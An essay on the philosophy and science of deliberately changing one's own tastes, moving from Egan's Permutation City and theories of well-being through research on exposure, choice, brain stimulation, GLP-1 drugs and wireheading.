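# Changing one's own tastes to enjoy a chosen activity: does it make a life better?

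## What does it mean to edit one's own tastes?

A self-edited taste is a liking or a want that a person deliberately gives themselves through training, drugs, brain interventions or, in thought experiments, direct rewriting of the mind. People already do a mild version of this when they teach themselves to enjoy black coffee. Philosophers who study well-being, meaning how good a life is for the person who lives it, disagree about whether such a change is a benefit. Someone who could come to love any activity would always have something enjoyable to do, but it is less obvious that their life would be going well.

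Greg Egan's science fiction novel *Permutation City* (1994) describes an extreme case. One of its characters, Peer, is a software simulation of a man named David Hawthorne. He lives in a simulated world whose computing power keeps growing, so he can expect to live for ever. In one chapter he is at his lathe, next to a warehouse that holds the 162,329 table legs he has made, and he can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. His exoself, a program that adjusts his mind, gave him this vocation at random and will sooner or later give him another. Each pursuit engrosses him completely while it lasts. Before woodwork he studied higher mathematics and proved several new results in group theory. Before that he wrote more than three hundred comic operas and staged most of them with puppets, and before that he spent sixty-seven years studying the human brain.

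Nobody forced this scheme on Peer. He likes it and defends it to his partner, Kate, who thinks he has "prosthetic interests" and could at least choose them more carefully. He answers that no obsession lasts more than fifty or a hundred years, and that a narrower range of options would only make him repeat himself sooner. She asks why he can't let himself get bored and move on, as people used to. He replies that her own long spells of dissatisfaction are just as arbitrary a choice, because she could edit them away. There is something to this, since once a person can rewrite their mind, leaving it alone is also a decision. Peer does keep a few things fixed, including his love for Kate, though they have not met for almost a decade when she calls him away from the lathe. Eliezer Yudkowsky found the passage horrifying, as he wrote in the essay *Complex Novelty*.

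Suppose a woman hates exercise. Her doctor has told her, correctly, that running three times a week would protect her heart and give her more healthy years, and she wants those years. But every run is miserable, and most weeks she finds an excuse not to run. Then someone offers her a safe pill that would permanently make her love running.

She has a reason to run before she takes the pill. If the pill didn't work, she would still have that reason, but it would be no easier to act on. Peer has no such reason to make table legs, because all the activity offers him is the enjoyment that the edit created. An immortal with nothing to do does seem to have good reason to acquire a taste for some absorbing pursuit, but chess would serve as well as carpentry.

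The two cases differ in other ways that could distort a comparison. Peer edits himself repeatedly, leaves the choice to chance and changes almost all of what he cares about, whereas the woman changes one taste, once. In *Attempting Immortality*, Farnell (2000) reads Peer as becoming a series of different people with only slight memories connecting them, which raises the worry that no single person remains to benefit. A fairer comparison would give the same woman a different pill, one that would make her love carving table legs that neither she nor anyone else has a use for. If taking that pill seems worse than taking the running pill, the missing reason is the most likely explanation.

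### Wanting, liking and valuing

A pill that makes someone "love" running could make them want it, like it or value it. Wanting a thing is being driven towards it, liking it is enjoying it when one has it, and valuing it is judging it worth having or doing. The woman already values running but does not like it. Whether she wants it depends on the sense of "want". Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, separates finding a thing truly appealing from merely being disposed to try to get it. On the mornings when she drags herself out, she wants to run only in the second sense.

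Heathwood connects this to the psychologist Kent Berridge, who argues that people can want something without liking it and that this helps to explain addiction. So the pill's effect would depend on which attitude it changed. If it raised only her wanting, she would feel compelled to run every morning and would hate every mile. If it raised only her liking, she might rarely run but be pleasantly surprised when she did. Raising only her valuing would do little, since she already thinks well of running. A pill worth considering would change wanting and liking together. Peer seems to have all three attitudes. He feels drawn to the lathe, enjoys it, and speaks up for the wood, the grain and the texture when Kate mocks him.

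Philosophers also distinguish basic desires, which are for things wanted for their own sake, from instrumental desires, which are for things wanted as a means. In Heathwood's example, a woman wants snow in the mountains only because she has planned a ski trip. She cancels the trip, the snow falls anyway, and it does her no good. For this reason, philosophers who tie well-being to desire usually count only basic desires. Heathwood notes a difficulty with this restriction, however. A father who hopes to see top marks on his son's report card may want them only as a means, yet he seems to gain something when they arrive.

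The running pill turns an instrumental desire into a basic one. Before taking it, the woman wants to run for the sake of her health, and she would give up running without regret if her doctor found that swimming worked better. Afterward she wants to run for its own sake, and would still want to run if she heard the same news. She has gained something new to care about, as well as a better way to look after her health.

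She also wants to want to run, which is a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have. The pill satisfies it. Peer has a vaguer wish for some new obsession every few decades, and nothing suggests that he wanted to care about table legs during his years of group theory. Some philosophers would give special weight to desires that a person wants to have. Heathwood objects that unreflective people and animals have no views about their own desires, yet their lives are not worthless. So wanting the new taste in advance may strengthen the case for an edit, but such a desire can hardly be necessary for benefiting from anything.

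Discovering that one likes something new is different from editing one's tastes. Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, imagines someone who likes Japanese food and has never tried Burmese food, but would love it far more after trying it. Yu uses the case to argue that people can have self-interested reasons to change what they want. This person's wants do change, but the first mouthful seems mostly to reveal a liking they were already disposed to have. The philosopher James Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes, gives an example that does involve changing a taste. He remarks that giving him caviar now would be no favour unless it came as part of some training for his palate. He has no liking for caviar to discover until the training has given him one.

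A rough test of whether someone needs to edit a taste is whether better information would be enough. For the Burmese food, tasting it is enough. The woman already knows how running feels to her, and knowing more about that would put her off further, so she has to change so that it feels different. In real cases the two are harder to separate, because a month of training both teaches a beginner about running and changes the beginner.

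### What the main theories of well-being imply

A theory of well-being is an account of what is good for a person in itself, apart from what it leads to. Being good for someone is different from simply being good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good *for* the painting. Most discussions start from the three families of theory that Derek Parfit distinguished in 1984, a division that *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* describes as standard but argues against. Hybrid theories combine elements of these families.

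Hedonism is the view that only pleasure is good for a person and only displeasure bad. In its simplest form, Jeremy Bentham's, a pleasure counts for more the longer and the more intense it is. A hedonist will tell the woman to take the pill, which swaps several wretched hours a week for pleasant ones and adds healthy years in which to have more of them. Peer comes out well too: if he enjoys the lathe as much as he enjoyed group theory, he lost nothing in the switch. (John Stuart Mill, who ranked some pleasures above others by their quality, would have had room to disagree.)

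According to desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want, with stronger desires counting for more. On the standard version, the desired thing only has to happen, and the person need not feel anything when it does. The woman already wants to be healthy, and running serves that desire, so the pill benefits her somewhat even apart from her new desire. Any benefit from Peer's edit has to come from the new desire alone. On the simplest desire theory, that benefit counts in full, since he wants to make table legs and makes them. But a desire theorist can also deny that anyone gains by acquiring a desire just in order to satisfy it, in which case the edit doesn't benefit him.

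Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not they want them. On this view the woman gains from whatever her better health makes possible, and the pill helps mainly by getting her out of the door, though her pleasure also counts if pleasure is on the list. Making table legs is probably not on any such list. Peer can count his enjoyment and perhaps his skill as goods, but he has to weigh them against the decade in which he did not see Kate. The same scheme of self-editing also gave him sixty-seven years of neuroscience and some new theorems, so an objective-list theorist can object to some of the pursuits it led him to without objecting to self-editing itself.

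Hybrid theorists hold that a person benefits most from wanting or enjoying things that are also worth wanting. Paul Forrester defends one such view in *The Desire Machine*. He argues that the more fitting a desire is, the more a person benefits from satisfying it. An attitude is fitting when its object merits it, as danger merits fear. Satisfying a less fitting desire may still have some value, so Peer may still benefit, but he would probably do better to want something else.

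The running pill poses a problem for a hybrid theory, even though it looks like the ideal case because it adds enjoyment to an activity that was already worthwhile. Running was worthwhile for the sake of her health, but the pill makes her want it for its own sake. If running is only a useful means, the object of her new basic desire has no more worth in itself than a table leg. A hybrid theorist can plausibly answer that physical skill and effort are worth wanting in their own right, but a skilled woodturner could defend turning table legs in much the same way.

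### Benefit, reasons and character

People who argue about cases like these often treat three questions as one: whether the edited life is better for the person, whether the person has reason to make the edit, and whether the edit is admirable or authentic. The answer to one can be yes while the answer to another is no.

Whether a person has reason to change her tastes may be a separate question from whether the change would benefit her. A prudential reason is one that comes from a person's own well-being, and Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change …?*, treats it as close to a truism that people have most prudential reason to do whatever is most in their interest. Dale Dorsey, whose book *A Theory of Prudence* Heathwood is answering, disagrees. He holds that two options can leave a person equally well off even though she has more prudential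 reason to choose the one that gives her what she already values over the one that changes her values to suit. Forrester sides with Heathwood but allows that the two questions are distinct in principle, and that a case where they had different answers would be an interesting discovery. A person can also have reasons unrelated to prudence. If the woman has small children who depend on her, she may have a moral reason to take the pill even if it would not benefit her.

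Kate's complaint about Peer is mostly about his character. She objects that he finds *everything* fulfilling and has stopped discriminating, but she never denies that he is enjoying himself. Forrester discusses an imaginary operation that makes a person want whatever actually happens, and similarly finds the patient pitiable because of the kind of person they have become. A hedonist could share Kate's scorn and still insist that Peer has a very good life. Conversely, a woman who slogs through thirty years of runs she hates may deserve more admiration than one who takes the pill, but have a worse life.

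Authenticity, living by motives that are one's own, is harder to separate from well-being. Yu points out that short descriptions of these cases leave out desires people tend to have, such as the desire to keep the wants that are central to who they are and the desire not to have their psychology changed artificially. If the woman has such desires, the pill frustrates them, and a desire theorist must subtract that loss from whatever she gains. Apart from his attachment to Kate, Peer seems to have few such desires left, so on a desire theory his edits may involve a smaller loss than her single pill would.

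## How far can people change what they enjoy?

The running pill does not exist, so anyone who wants to change a taste has to use slower or cruder methods. In an online discussion, *How can one change what they consider "fun"?*, a student describes deeply admiring mathematics and physics. Noticing a link between group theory and quantum mechanics was thrilling, but the student says fifty rounds of the fighting game Skullgirls would probably have been more fun. The student wants to swap the two passions and asks how.

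The people who reply disagree about whether anyone can change what they enjoy. One cites a "fascination lottery", in which people are stuck with whatever interests they draw. Another claims they can make anything interesting through willpower. A third points out that many people who say they don't enjoy dancing have only tried it once or twice, somewhere stressful. Such people may only need to discover a taste they already have. The student is in a harder position because they have done plenty of mathematics and enjoyed it, but not as much as the games.

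### Practice, framing and habit

The mildest method is repeated exposure, and for small changes it works fairly well. Pliner (1982), in *The Effects of Mere Exposure on Liking for Edible Substances*, had volunteers taste unfamiliar tropical fruit juices up to twenty times each. The juices they came to like best were the ones they had tasted most often. Wardle, Cooke and colleagues (2003), in *Increasing Children's Acceptance of Vegetables*, ran a randomised trial with 156 parents of children aged two to six. One group gave their child a taste of a particular vegetable every day for two weeks, a second received nutritional advice and a leaflet, and a third carried on as usual. The children who tasted the vegetable daily gained more liking for it than those in the other two groups, and ate more of it afterward.

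Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner (2004), in *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure*, found that when people half-listened to music while doing something else, their liking for a piece increased with the number of times they had heard it. When people listened closely to realistic music, their liking rose at first and then fell with further exposure.

In these studies exposure changed liking, which is what most needs to change in the woman who hates running. But the researchers mostly started with unfamiliar things rather than things people already loathed. Running might become more pleasant for her as she gets fitter, but she has been exposed to it for years, so it is hard to see why familiarity alone would help.

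She might do better to change how she runs. In *Once a Boring Task Always a Boring Task?*, Sansone, Weir and colleagues (1992) gave students a tedious copying task and told some of them that doing it regularly would be good for their health. Students given this reason to persist were more likely to find ways to make the copying interesting, for instance by varying their lettering, and those who did so were more willing to do the task again. They were partly enjoying a game they had added to the copying, and it isn't clear that they came to like copying itself. That may not matter in practice, since a runner who enjoys exploring new streets is still running.

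People cannot come to like running simply by deciding to. In *A Taste for Habits*, Arielli (2024) explains that a taste is closer to a habit than to an emotion. It is an inclination that builds up through repetition, and disapproving of it does not change it. For example, a good argument might convince a listener that atonal music is important, but the listener would not enjoy it any more than before. An emotion, by contrast, can change as soon as a person reacts to it. A mother who feels ashamed of her anger at her crying baby may find that the anger has gone.

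According to Arielli, people can try to acquire a taste indirectly. They can listen again and again, act as though they already had the taste, spend time with people who do have it, or look for similarities between the new thing and things they already enjoy. Any enjoyment that follows is a by-product, an idea Arielli borrows from the philosopher Jon Elster, who argued that nobody can produce states such as spontaneity or love just by willing them. People can also drift from their original goal, because they change along the way.

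Arielli makes two stronger claims that are less convincing. The first is that if a person could acquire a taste instantly by an act of will, they must already have had it in some form. But being able to get something at once is different from having it, just as someone who can stand up whenever they like may still be sitting down. The second is that any real change of taste must take time and effort, not just that it usually does. This claim would be false if a drug or an electrode changed a person's taste overnight and the new taste behaved like any other. Arielli's case against willpower would still hold, since neither a drug nor an electrode is an act of will.

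### Learning to like what one has chosen

People may also shift their preferences without trying, just by making a choice. The psychologist Jack Brehm (1956), in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, asked women to rate the desirability of eight products, such as a toaster and a portable radio. He then let each woman choose one of two of them as a gift and asked her to rate all eight again. On average, ratings rose for the chosen product and fell for the rejected one, especially when the two had first been rated similarly. The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance, the idea that people feel uncomfortable about having given up something good and ease the discomfort by deciding it wasn't so good after all.

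For half a century psychologists treated this as solid evidence that choosing changes preferences. Then Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that the ratings would move apart even if nobody's preferences had changed. Suppose a woman's settled liking is 6 for the toaster and 5 for the radio, but her ratings are a little noisy and she first gives both a 5. Because the two are tied, the experimenter asks her to choose between them, and she picks the toaster because she likes it more. When she rates them again, the noise has gone and she gives the toaster a 6 and the radio a 5. Her choice revealed a preference that the first ratings had missed, but the new gap makes it look as though choosing created that preference.

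To test this, Chen and Risen had some participants rate the items twice before choosing. These participants' ratings still moved apart in the direction of the choice they were about to make, even though a choice cannot affect ratings already given. Researchers can therefore attribute to choosing only the movement beyond what occurs in a group like this one.

Choosing between options does seem to change how much people like them. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them*, pooled about forty studies designed to separate this change from the preferences people already had. They found an average effect of about 0.4 in Cohen's d, which measures the difference between two averages relative to how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The change can also last, as Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012) found in *Is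 Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* They could still detect it two and a half to three years after people had made hypothetical choices between holiday destinations.

So Brehm was probably right, but the effect is of limited use for changing tastes. It widens the gap between options a person already likes about equally, and nothing in these experiments suggests that choosing to run could make someone who hates running love it. The ratings also mostly measure how desirable something seems, which is closer to wanting or valuing it than to enjoying it. Still, if the woman is torn between running and swimming, she may do slightly better to choose for herself than to let her doctor choose.

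Economists have started to model a more deliberate kind of choice. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021) suppose that people choose worldviews that shape how they evaluate their experiences. People judge their future partly by the worldview they have now and partly by the one they expect to have. The paper uses the term "mindset flexibility" for the trait that determines how much weight each worldview gets.

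In a simplified example, a year of running is worth −4 to the woman by her present outlook and +6 by the outlook of someone who loves it, while not running is worth zero. If her flexibility is *f*, she values the prospect of becoming a runner at (1 − *f*) × (−4) + *f* × 6. When *f* is 0.2, this equals −2, so she stays as she is. When *f* is 0.5, it equals +1, so she makes the change. The two options are equal in value at *f* = 0.4. An inflexible person values the change less because they go on judging its results by their old outlook.

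The model helps to explain why two people with the same opportunity to change might respond differently. But it is weak evidence of how far tastes can change, because it assumes that people can choose an outlook. It is also mainly about judgments, and someone could sincerely adopt a keen runner's worldview and still find running physically uncomfortable.

### Brain stimulation and dopamine drugs

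One dramatic change of taste happened by accident. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a Dutch patient, Mr. B., who had had obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. When other treatments failed, surgeons implanted electrodes to stimulate his nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. Within six months, with the help of behavioural therapy, his disorder went from extremely severe to mild.

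Mr. B. had never been a great music lover. For decades he had listened to Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and the Rolling Stones, whom he liked best. About half a year after the operation, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and for years played almost nothing else. He preferred the recordings from the seventies and eighties because Cash's voice was fuller by then. The songs never began to annoy him. But whenever the stimulators ran down or were accidentally switched off, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favourites, apparently without noticing.

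The stimulation seems to have changed both wanting and liking, since he sought the music out and also loved it when he heard it. Mantione and colleagues don't think he had merely swapped one compulsion for another, because he felt no anxiety before listening and no discomfort when something prevented him from listening. Another possibility is that the stimulation changed his self-image, and Johnny Cash's music may have suited how he now saw himself. He had become so calm and confident that he called himself "Mr. B. II", and when he played the songs he felt like the hero of a film. A single case can't settle how the stimulation worked, but his old taste returned whenever the current stopped, which is good evidence that the stimulation was sustaining the new one.

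This case also counts against Arielli's claim that a real change of taste has to be slow. The stimulation had been running for months, but as far as anyone can tell, the liking arrived suddenly, with one song, and it was as deep and discriminating as an ordinary taste.

Drugs that act on dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation, can also give people new pursuits, though often unhappy ones. Doctors prescribe these drugs for Parkinson's disease, in which the brain loses cells that make dopamine. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (Weintraub, Koester and colleagues, 2010) surveyed 3,090 patients for compulsive gambling, buying, sexual behaviour and binge eating. Among those taking dopamine agonists, which imitate dopamine, 17.1% had at least one of these problems, compared with 6.9% of those not taking them. The study surveyed patients only once and did not assign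 drugs at random, so the drugs may not account for the whole gap.

Some patients with Parkinson's disease develop something closer to a hobby, which clinicians call punding. They spend hours sorting, collecting, or taking things apart and reassembling them, for no particular purpose. In *Punding in Parkinson's Disease*, Evans, Katzenschlager and colleagues (2004) identified it in 17 of 123 patients. Those affected admitted that the activity was disruptive and unproductive, but became irritable and low when their families tried to stop them.

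Punding is a little like Peer's making of table legs, but Peer endorses his carpentry and delights in it. The patients felt driven to do something they did not think worth doing. This suggests that the change was mainly in what they wanted to do, although some of them may also have enjoyed it.

### Drugs that weaken a craving

GLP-1 drugs come closer than any other widely used drugs to changing what people enjoy. They imitate a gut hormone that helps regulate appetite, and doctors prescribe them for diabetes and obesity. Unexpectedly, some patients taking them reported that they had also lost interest in alcohol.

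In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025) tested one of these drugs on 48 people who were not trying to cut down. For nine weeks, half received low doses of semaglutide and half a placebo. Semaglutide reduced weekly craving, with a standardised effect of −0.39 (the researchers counted 0.30 as medium and 0.50 as large). It also reduced how much people drank on drinking days, but not how many days they drank.

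The same trial included a laboratory session in which the researchers offered participants their favourite drink and paid them to delay starting it. Semaglutide made no detectable difference to whether they drank or how long they waited. But among the 25 people with complete data, those on semaglutide drank less once they had started. The drug may therefore have made further drinks less appealing without making the first less tempting.

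*Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, in people who did want help. All 108 patients also had obesity. For 26 weeks all could attend cognitive behavioural therapy, and half also received semaglutide, working up to a much higher dose than in the earlier trial. The proportion of days on which they drank heavily fell by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and by 26.4 with placebo. After adjustment for each patient's starting level, the difference was 13.7 points (Cohen's d = 0.57). Craving, on a scale from 0 to 30, fell by 9.2 points with semaglutide and 6.1 with placebo. Craving in the placebo group thus fell about two-thirds as much, through therapy, the passage of time or the patients' own decision to seek treatment.

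Results for semaglutide tablets are more mixed. AJMC's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Heavy Drinking in Alcohol Use Disorder?* (2026) describes an eight-week trial at the University of Colorado with 50 participants. Everyday craving and heavy drinking fell, but the drug did not significantly outperform the placebo on the trial's main measure, which was craving in response to alcohol cues in the laboratory. Participants on placebo were also better than those on semaglutide at guessing which they had received, so expectations may have affected what people reported.

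Craving is a kind of wanting, so a person whose craving score falls may still like the taste of wine as much as before. The drugs also may not act on desire directly. In the trial by Klausen and colleagues, 31 of the 54 patients on semaglutide had nausea at some point, compared with four on placebo. Some patients may have drunk less because they felt sick, which would not really be a change in their taste for alcohol.

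Experiments with food show more clearly what happens to desire. Martin, Carmichael and colleagues (2025), in *Tirzepatide on ingestive behavior in adults with overweight or obesity*, randomly assigned 114 people to a placebo or to one of two drugs: tirzepatide, which imitates GLP-1 and a second gut hormone, or liraglutide, an older GLP-1 drug. After three weeks, they served a lunch at which people could eat as much as they liked. Compared with placebo, tirzepatide cut the amount eaten by about 525 calories, from a starting average of around 900. It weakened cravings for sweets, starches, fatty food and fast food, but not for fruit and vegetables. How hard people were consciously trying to limit their eating did not differ significantly between tirzepatide and placebo. The participants seem to have eaten less because they wanted the food less, not because they had become better at resisting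 it.

It is uncertain whether they enjoyed it less. *Quieting "Food Noise"* (2026) describes a brain-scanning experiment by van Bloemendaal and colleagues in which a light signalled that a sip of chocolate milk was coming, so the researchers could separate the response to expecting the milk from the response to tasting it. When participants with obesity were given a placebo, their brains' reward areas responded strongly to the light and weakly to the milk. Exenatide, another GLP-1 drug, reduced the response to the light and raised the response to the milk to a more normal level. If those responses track wanting and liking, the drug lowered wanting and, if anything, raised liking.

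However, *How the Sea Salt Chocolate Cookie Became a Thing* (2026) cites a systematic review of randomised trials in which GLP-1 drugs reduced both liking and wanting for high-fat foods. The two findings may not conflict, since one is based on the brain's response to a sip of milk and the other on people's ratings of fatty food. The drugs' effect on wanting is fairly consistent across these studies, but their effect on liking may depend on the food, the person and how researchers measure it.

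### Choosing a particular taste

The imagined pill gives the woman a permanent love of one chosen activity and changes nothing else about her. No existing method can do that on request.

The effects of the drugs and devices may not last once treatment stops. Singh and Das (2026) point out in *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* that no randomised trial has shown that the benefit to drinkers continues after they stop the drug. Mr. B. loved Johnny Cash's music for years, but only while the batteries in his device were working.

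They are also hard to direct at a particular taste. Nobody chose Johnny Cash for Mr. B., who happened to hear him on the radio. A clinic could play a chosen singer to its next patient, but one case gives little reason to expect the same result. GLP-1 drugs are more predictable, but they mostly weaken existing wants, and nothing in these trials suggests that they could make anyone long to go running. They may also weaken wants other than the one a person hoped to lose. Among the 13 participants who smoked in the trial by Hendershot and colleagues, those on semaglutide cut down more than those on placebo, and in the Colorado trial the drug reduced cannabis use among those who used it. Klausen and colleagues, however, found no significant effect on smoking.

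For Mr. B., the side effects were larger than the change of taste. The stimulation that made him a fan of Johnny Cash also helped to relieve decades of anxiety, made him assertive and stopped him listening to the Rolling Stones. He had every reason to be pleased, but someone who wanted only a new favourite singer would have got these other changes too.

Habit is much easier to direct at a chosen activity. A person who practises the piano for years may come to love it, and will probably keep their other tastes, but they may also come to hate it. The woman could run with friends, pick routes she finds interesting and keep it up for six months. Some people learn to enjoy running that way, but she can't know in advance whether she will. If she doesn't, her doctor can't prescribe anything that would make her love it.

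## How does an edited taste differ from pleasure given by a drug or an electrode?

Someone who only wants to feel good might try to skip the running. Wireheading means producing pleasure or reward by acting on the brain directly, without the activity that would normally cause it. The idea goes back to 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that rats would work to send a small electric current into certain parts of their own brains. The discovery launched the study of the brain's reward circuits, as *Dopamine and Beyond* recounts, and rats preferred the current even to food and water.

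*The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* describes later experiments in which rats ran uphill over hurdles, or endured shocks to their feet, to reach a lever that stimulated the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres involved in reward. Some kept pressing the lever for 24 hours or more, until they collapsed from exhaustion. In one unpublished account, macaques gripped the control so hard at the end of a session that a mechanic had to use a motor from an aircraft's landing gear to pull it away.

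Some rats reportedly starved because they would not leave the lever to eat. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* tested continuous stimulation of the same bundle in rats for up to six weeks. The rats lost weight at first, but the loss levelled off within three weeks and they then gained weight. The paper concluded that the reward does not override the need to eat. But these rats got the current whatever they did, so the result doesn't rule out that rats would starve if they had to keep pressing a lever to get it.

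Around 1970 the New Orleans psychiatrist Robert Heath put electrodes into the brain of a depressed 24-year-old man, known as Patient B-19, partly to try to stop him being attracted to other men. Heath gave him a button to switch on the current. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* says the man pressed it about 1,500 times in one three-hour session and protested vigorously when the session ended. Heath reported that the current gave him feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth.

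B-19's frantic pressing shows only that he wanted the current, and he may not have liked it much. In the BBC's *The science of addiction*, Kent Berridge says the stimulation made B-19 extremely sexually aroused, and arousal is partly an urge for something one hasn't got yet.

Berridge and Terry Robinson separated wanting from liking in animals. Rats, like newborn babies, lick their lips at something sweet and grimace at something bitter, so researchers can look for these signs of enjoyment. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, review experiments in which suppressing dopamine made rats less keen to seek out food, but neither suppressing it nor destroying the dopamine pathway reduced their lip-licking when they tasted sugar. Stimulating opioid receptors in a few small "hotspots" increased lip-licking, by more than 200% at some sites.

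Studies in people have found similar results. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, giving people L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine in the brain, does not make them report more pleasure. The dopamine surge that amphetamine causes is a poor predictor of how much people like the drug, but a better predictor of how much more of it they want.

Berridge and Kringelbach therefore suggest that the classic pleasure electrodes may not have produced pleasure. The evidence hardly supports a stronger claim, since Heath did report pleasure. But if they are right, B-19 was more like the addict Derek Parfit imagined, whose drug gives him a strong daily craving for more but no enjoyment, and a hedonist would have no reason to envy him. The wirehead who troubles philosophers is imaginary, and his electrode reliably produces liking.

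An electrode can also give someone a taste, as Mr. B.'s did when he came to love Johnny Cash's music. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* describes a woman with Parkinson's disease who began brain stimulation while also taking L-DOPA. In the first few weeks she was euphoric, fell in love with two neurologists and tried to kiss people. Over time the effect narrowed to a persistent addiction to shopping. The same kind of device can therefore produce general euphoria at one time and a specific craving at another, and whether someone counts as a wirehead depends on the state they end up in, not how they got there.

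### The experience machine

The most famous thought experiment about artificial happiness, from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974), involves much more than pleasure. Nozick imagines neuropsychologists who can give people any experience they like. A customer floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, and it seems to her that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She picks two years of experiences from a large library, then comes out for a few minutes or hours to pick the next two. While she is inside, she doesn't know she is in a tank. In Nozick's 1989 version, the question is whether to go in for life.

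Nozick thinks people would refuse to plug into an experience machine, for three reasons. They want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thinks there is no fact about whether someone who has spent years in a tank is brave or kind. And they want contact with something deeper than a world other people made up.

He then imagines a transformation machine, which would turn people into whatever sort of person they wanted to be. This is close to rewriting one's tastes directly. He thinks nobody would use it to perfect themselves and then climb into the experience machine, and concludes that something must matter besides a person's experiences and character. He does not say that using the transformation machine on its own would be a mistake. He is most disturbed that such machines live people's lives for them. The running pill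 would spare the woman the work of learning to like running, but she would still have to run.

An edited taste therefore differs from the other kinds of artificial pleasure in several ways:

| | Is the pleasure about anything? | Does the person do anything? | Are they in touch with the world? | Do they still care about other things? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrode that produces pleasure | No | Presses a button, at most | Yes, but they may ignore it | Perhaps not while the current is on offer |
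| Experience machine | Yes, but about events that aren't happening | No, though they seem to | No | Yes, but they can no longer do anything about them |
| Euphoric drug | Often nothing in particular | Whatever they would do anyway | Yes, though bad news may not sink in | Possibly less than before |
| Edited taste | Yes, the activity | Yes, the activity | Yes | Depends on how much the edit changes |

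The running pill does well in every column, but an edit that changed more could do badly in the last one. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts a case from the philosopher Richard Arneson, in which a happy man takes a pill that makes him want only to learn about the world. He abandons his spouse, his friends, his career in philosophy and his mountain biking, lives on his savings and reads all day, happier than ever. He knows exactly what he has given up, so he isn't living in a dream. The patient in *The Desire Machine*, who comes to want whatever actually happens, is under no illusion either. If these people have lost something, it must be something other than contact with reality.

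### Is equal pleasure equally good?

A hedonist can accept everything in the table and deny that any of it matters in itself. On this view, if two people feel equally good for equally long, their lives are going equally well, whether the feeling comes from an electrode or a run, because nothing can be good or bad for a person unless it affects their experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that a hedonist can agree that winning a Nobel Prize makes someone's life better, but only because of what it leads to, such as pleasure.

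So a hedonist may still recommend the running pill over an electrode, because it adds healthy years. The table-leg pill doesn't. If it and the electrode were equally pleasant and had no other effects, a hedonist would have to be indifferent between them.

Guy Kahane (2011), in *Reasons to Feel, Reasons to Take Pills*, agrees that people have reason to feel good, but argues that they also have "affective reasons" to feel particular things because the situation calls for them. People have reason to grieve when someone they love dies, although grief can be excruciating, and few think it would be right to take a nice holiday if it would prevent the grief. Kahane concludes that affective reasons usually take priority over reasons to feel good. It seems wrong for a man to take a pill that greatly reduces his misery after a break-up if that misery is in proportion to what has happened, but he has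 a strong reason to take it if he is more miserable than the situation warrants.

A feeling that suits a person's situation can still be lacking if it isn't a response to that situation. Suppose someone's life is going well and a pill makes her happy. In Kahane's terms, her happiness conforms to her reasons, but she isn't responding to them, because the pill causes it. He compares her to a man whose upbringing prevents him from believing in evolution, despite overwhelming evidence, and who takes a pill that makes him believe it. His new belief is true, but it isn't based on the evidence. Kahane adds that believing it this way may still be better than not believing it at all.

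Despite these worries, Kahane mostly favours pills that improve mood. They might make people better at noticing what is good in their lives, in which case their happiness would be a response after all. He also thinks people should, on the whole, direct more of their feelings towards the good than the bad. He adds that ordinary moods respond poorly to reasons, since they depend heavily on genes and tend to return to their usual level after a lottery win or a bereavement. He overstates this when he writes that even the most dramatic events leave people's basic mood largely unaffected. His own footnote allows that people do not always fully adapt to severe disability, and that close relationships have lasting effects. But his argument only requires that moods fairly often match circumstances badly, which is plausible.

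How far this applies to tastes depends on the kind of enjoyment. Kahane exempts physical pleasure, since nobody can sensibly criticise a man for not enjoying his meal. If the pill only made running feel pleasant to the woman, she would not be ignoring any reason to feel otherwise. The same goes for someone who likes the feel of wood turning on a lathe. But Peer's attitude goes beyond physical pleasure. He finds the prospect of his two-hundred-thousandth table leg more satisfying than anything else he can imagine, and we can fairly ask whether a table leg merits that much satisfaction.

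We can test whether a person with an edited taste is responding to the activity by checking whether her enjoyment varies with it. The pill has made the woman appreciate running if she enjoys a good run more than a bad one and is pleased when she gets faster. If she enjoys every run equally, even one on a sprained ankle, the pill is working more like an electrode. Mr. B. passes this test because he preferred the recordings on which Cash's voice was fuller.

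Kahane's argument does not refute hedonism, however, because he explicitly leaves open whether responding well to affective reasons makes a person's own life go better. A hedonist can agree that a widow ought to grieve and still hold that the grief is simply bad for her.

### Does editing collapse into wireheading?

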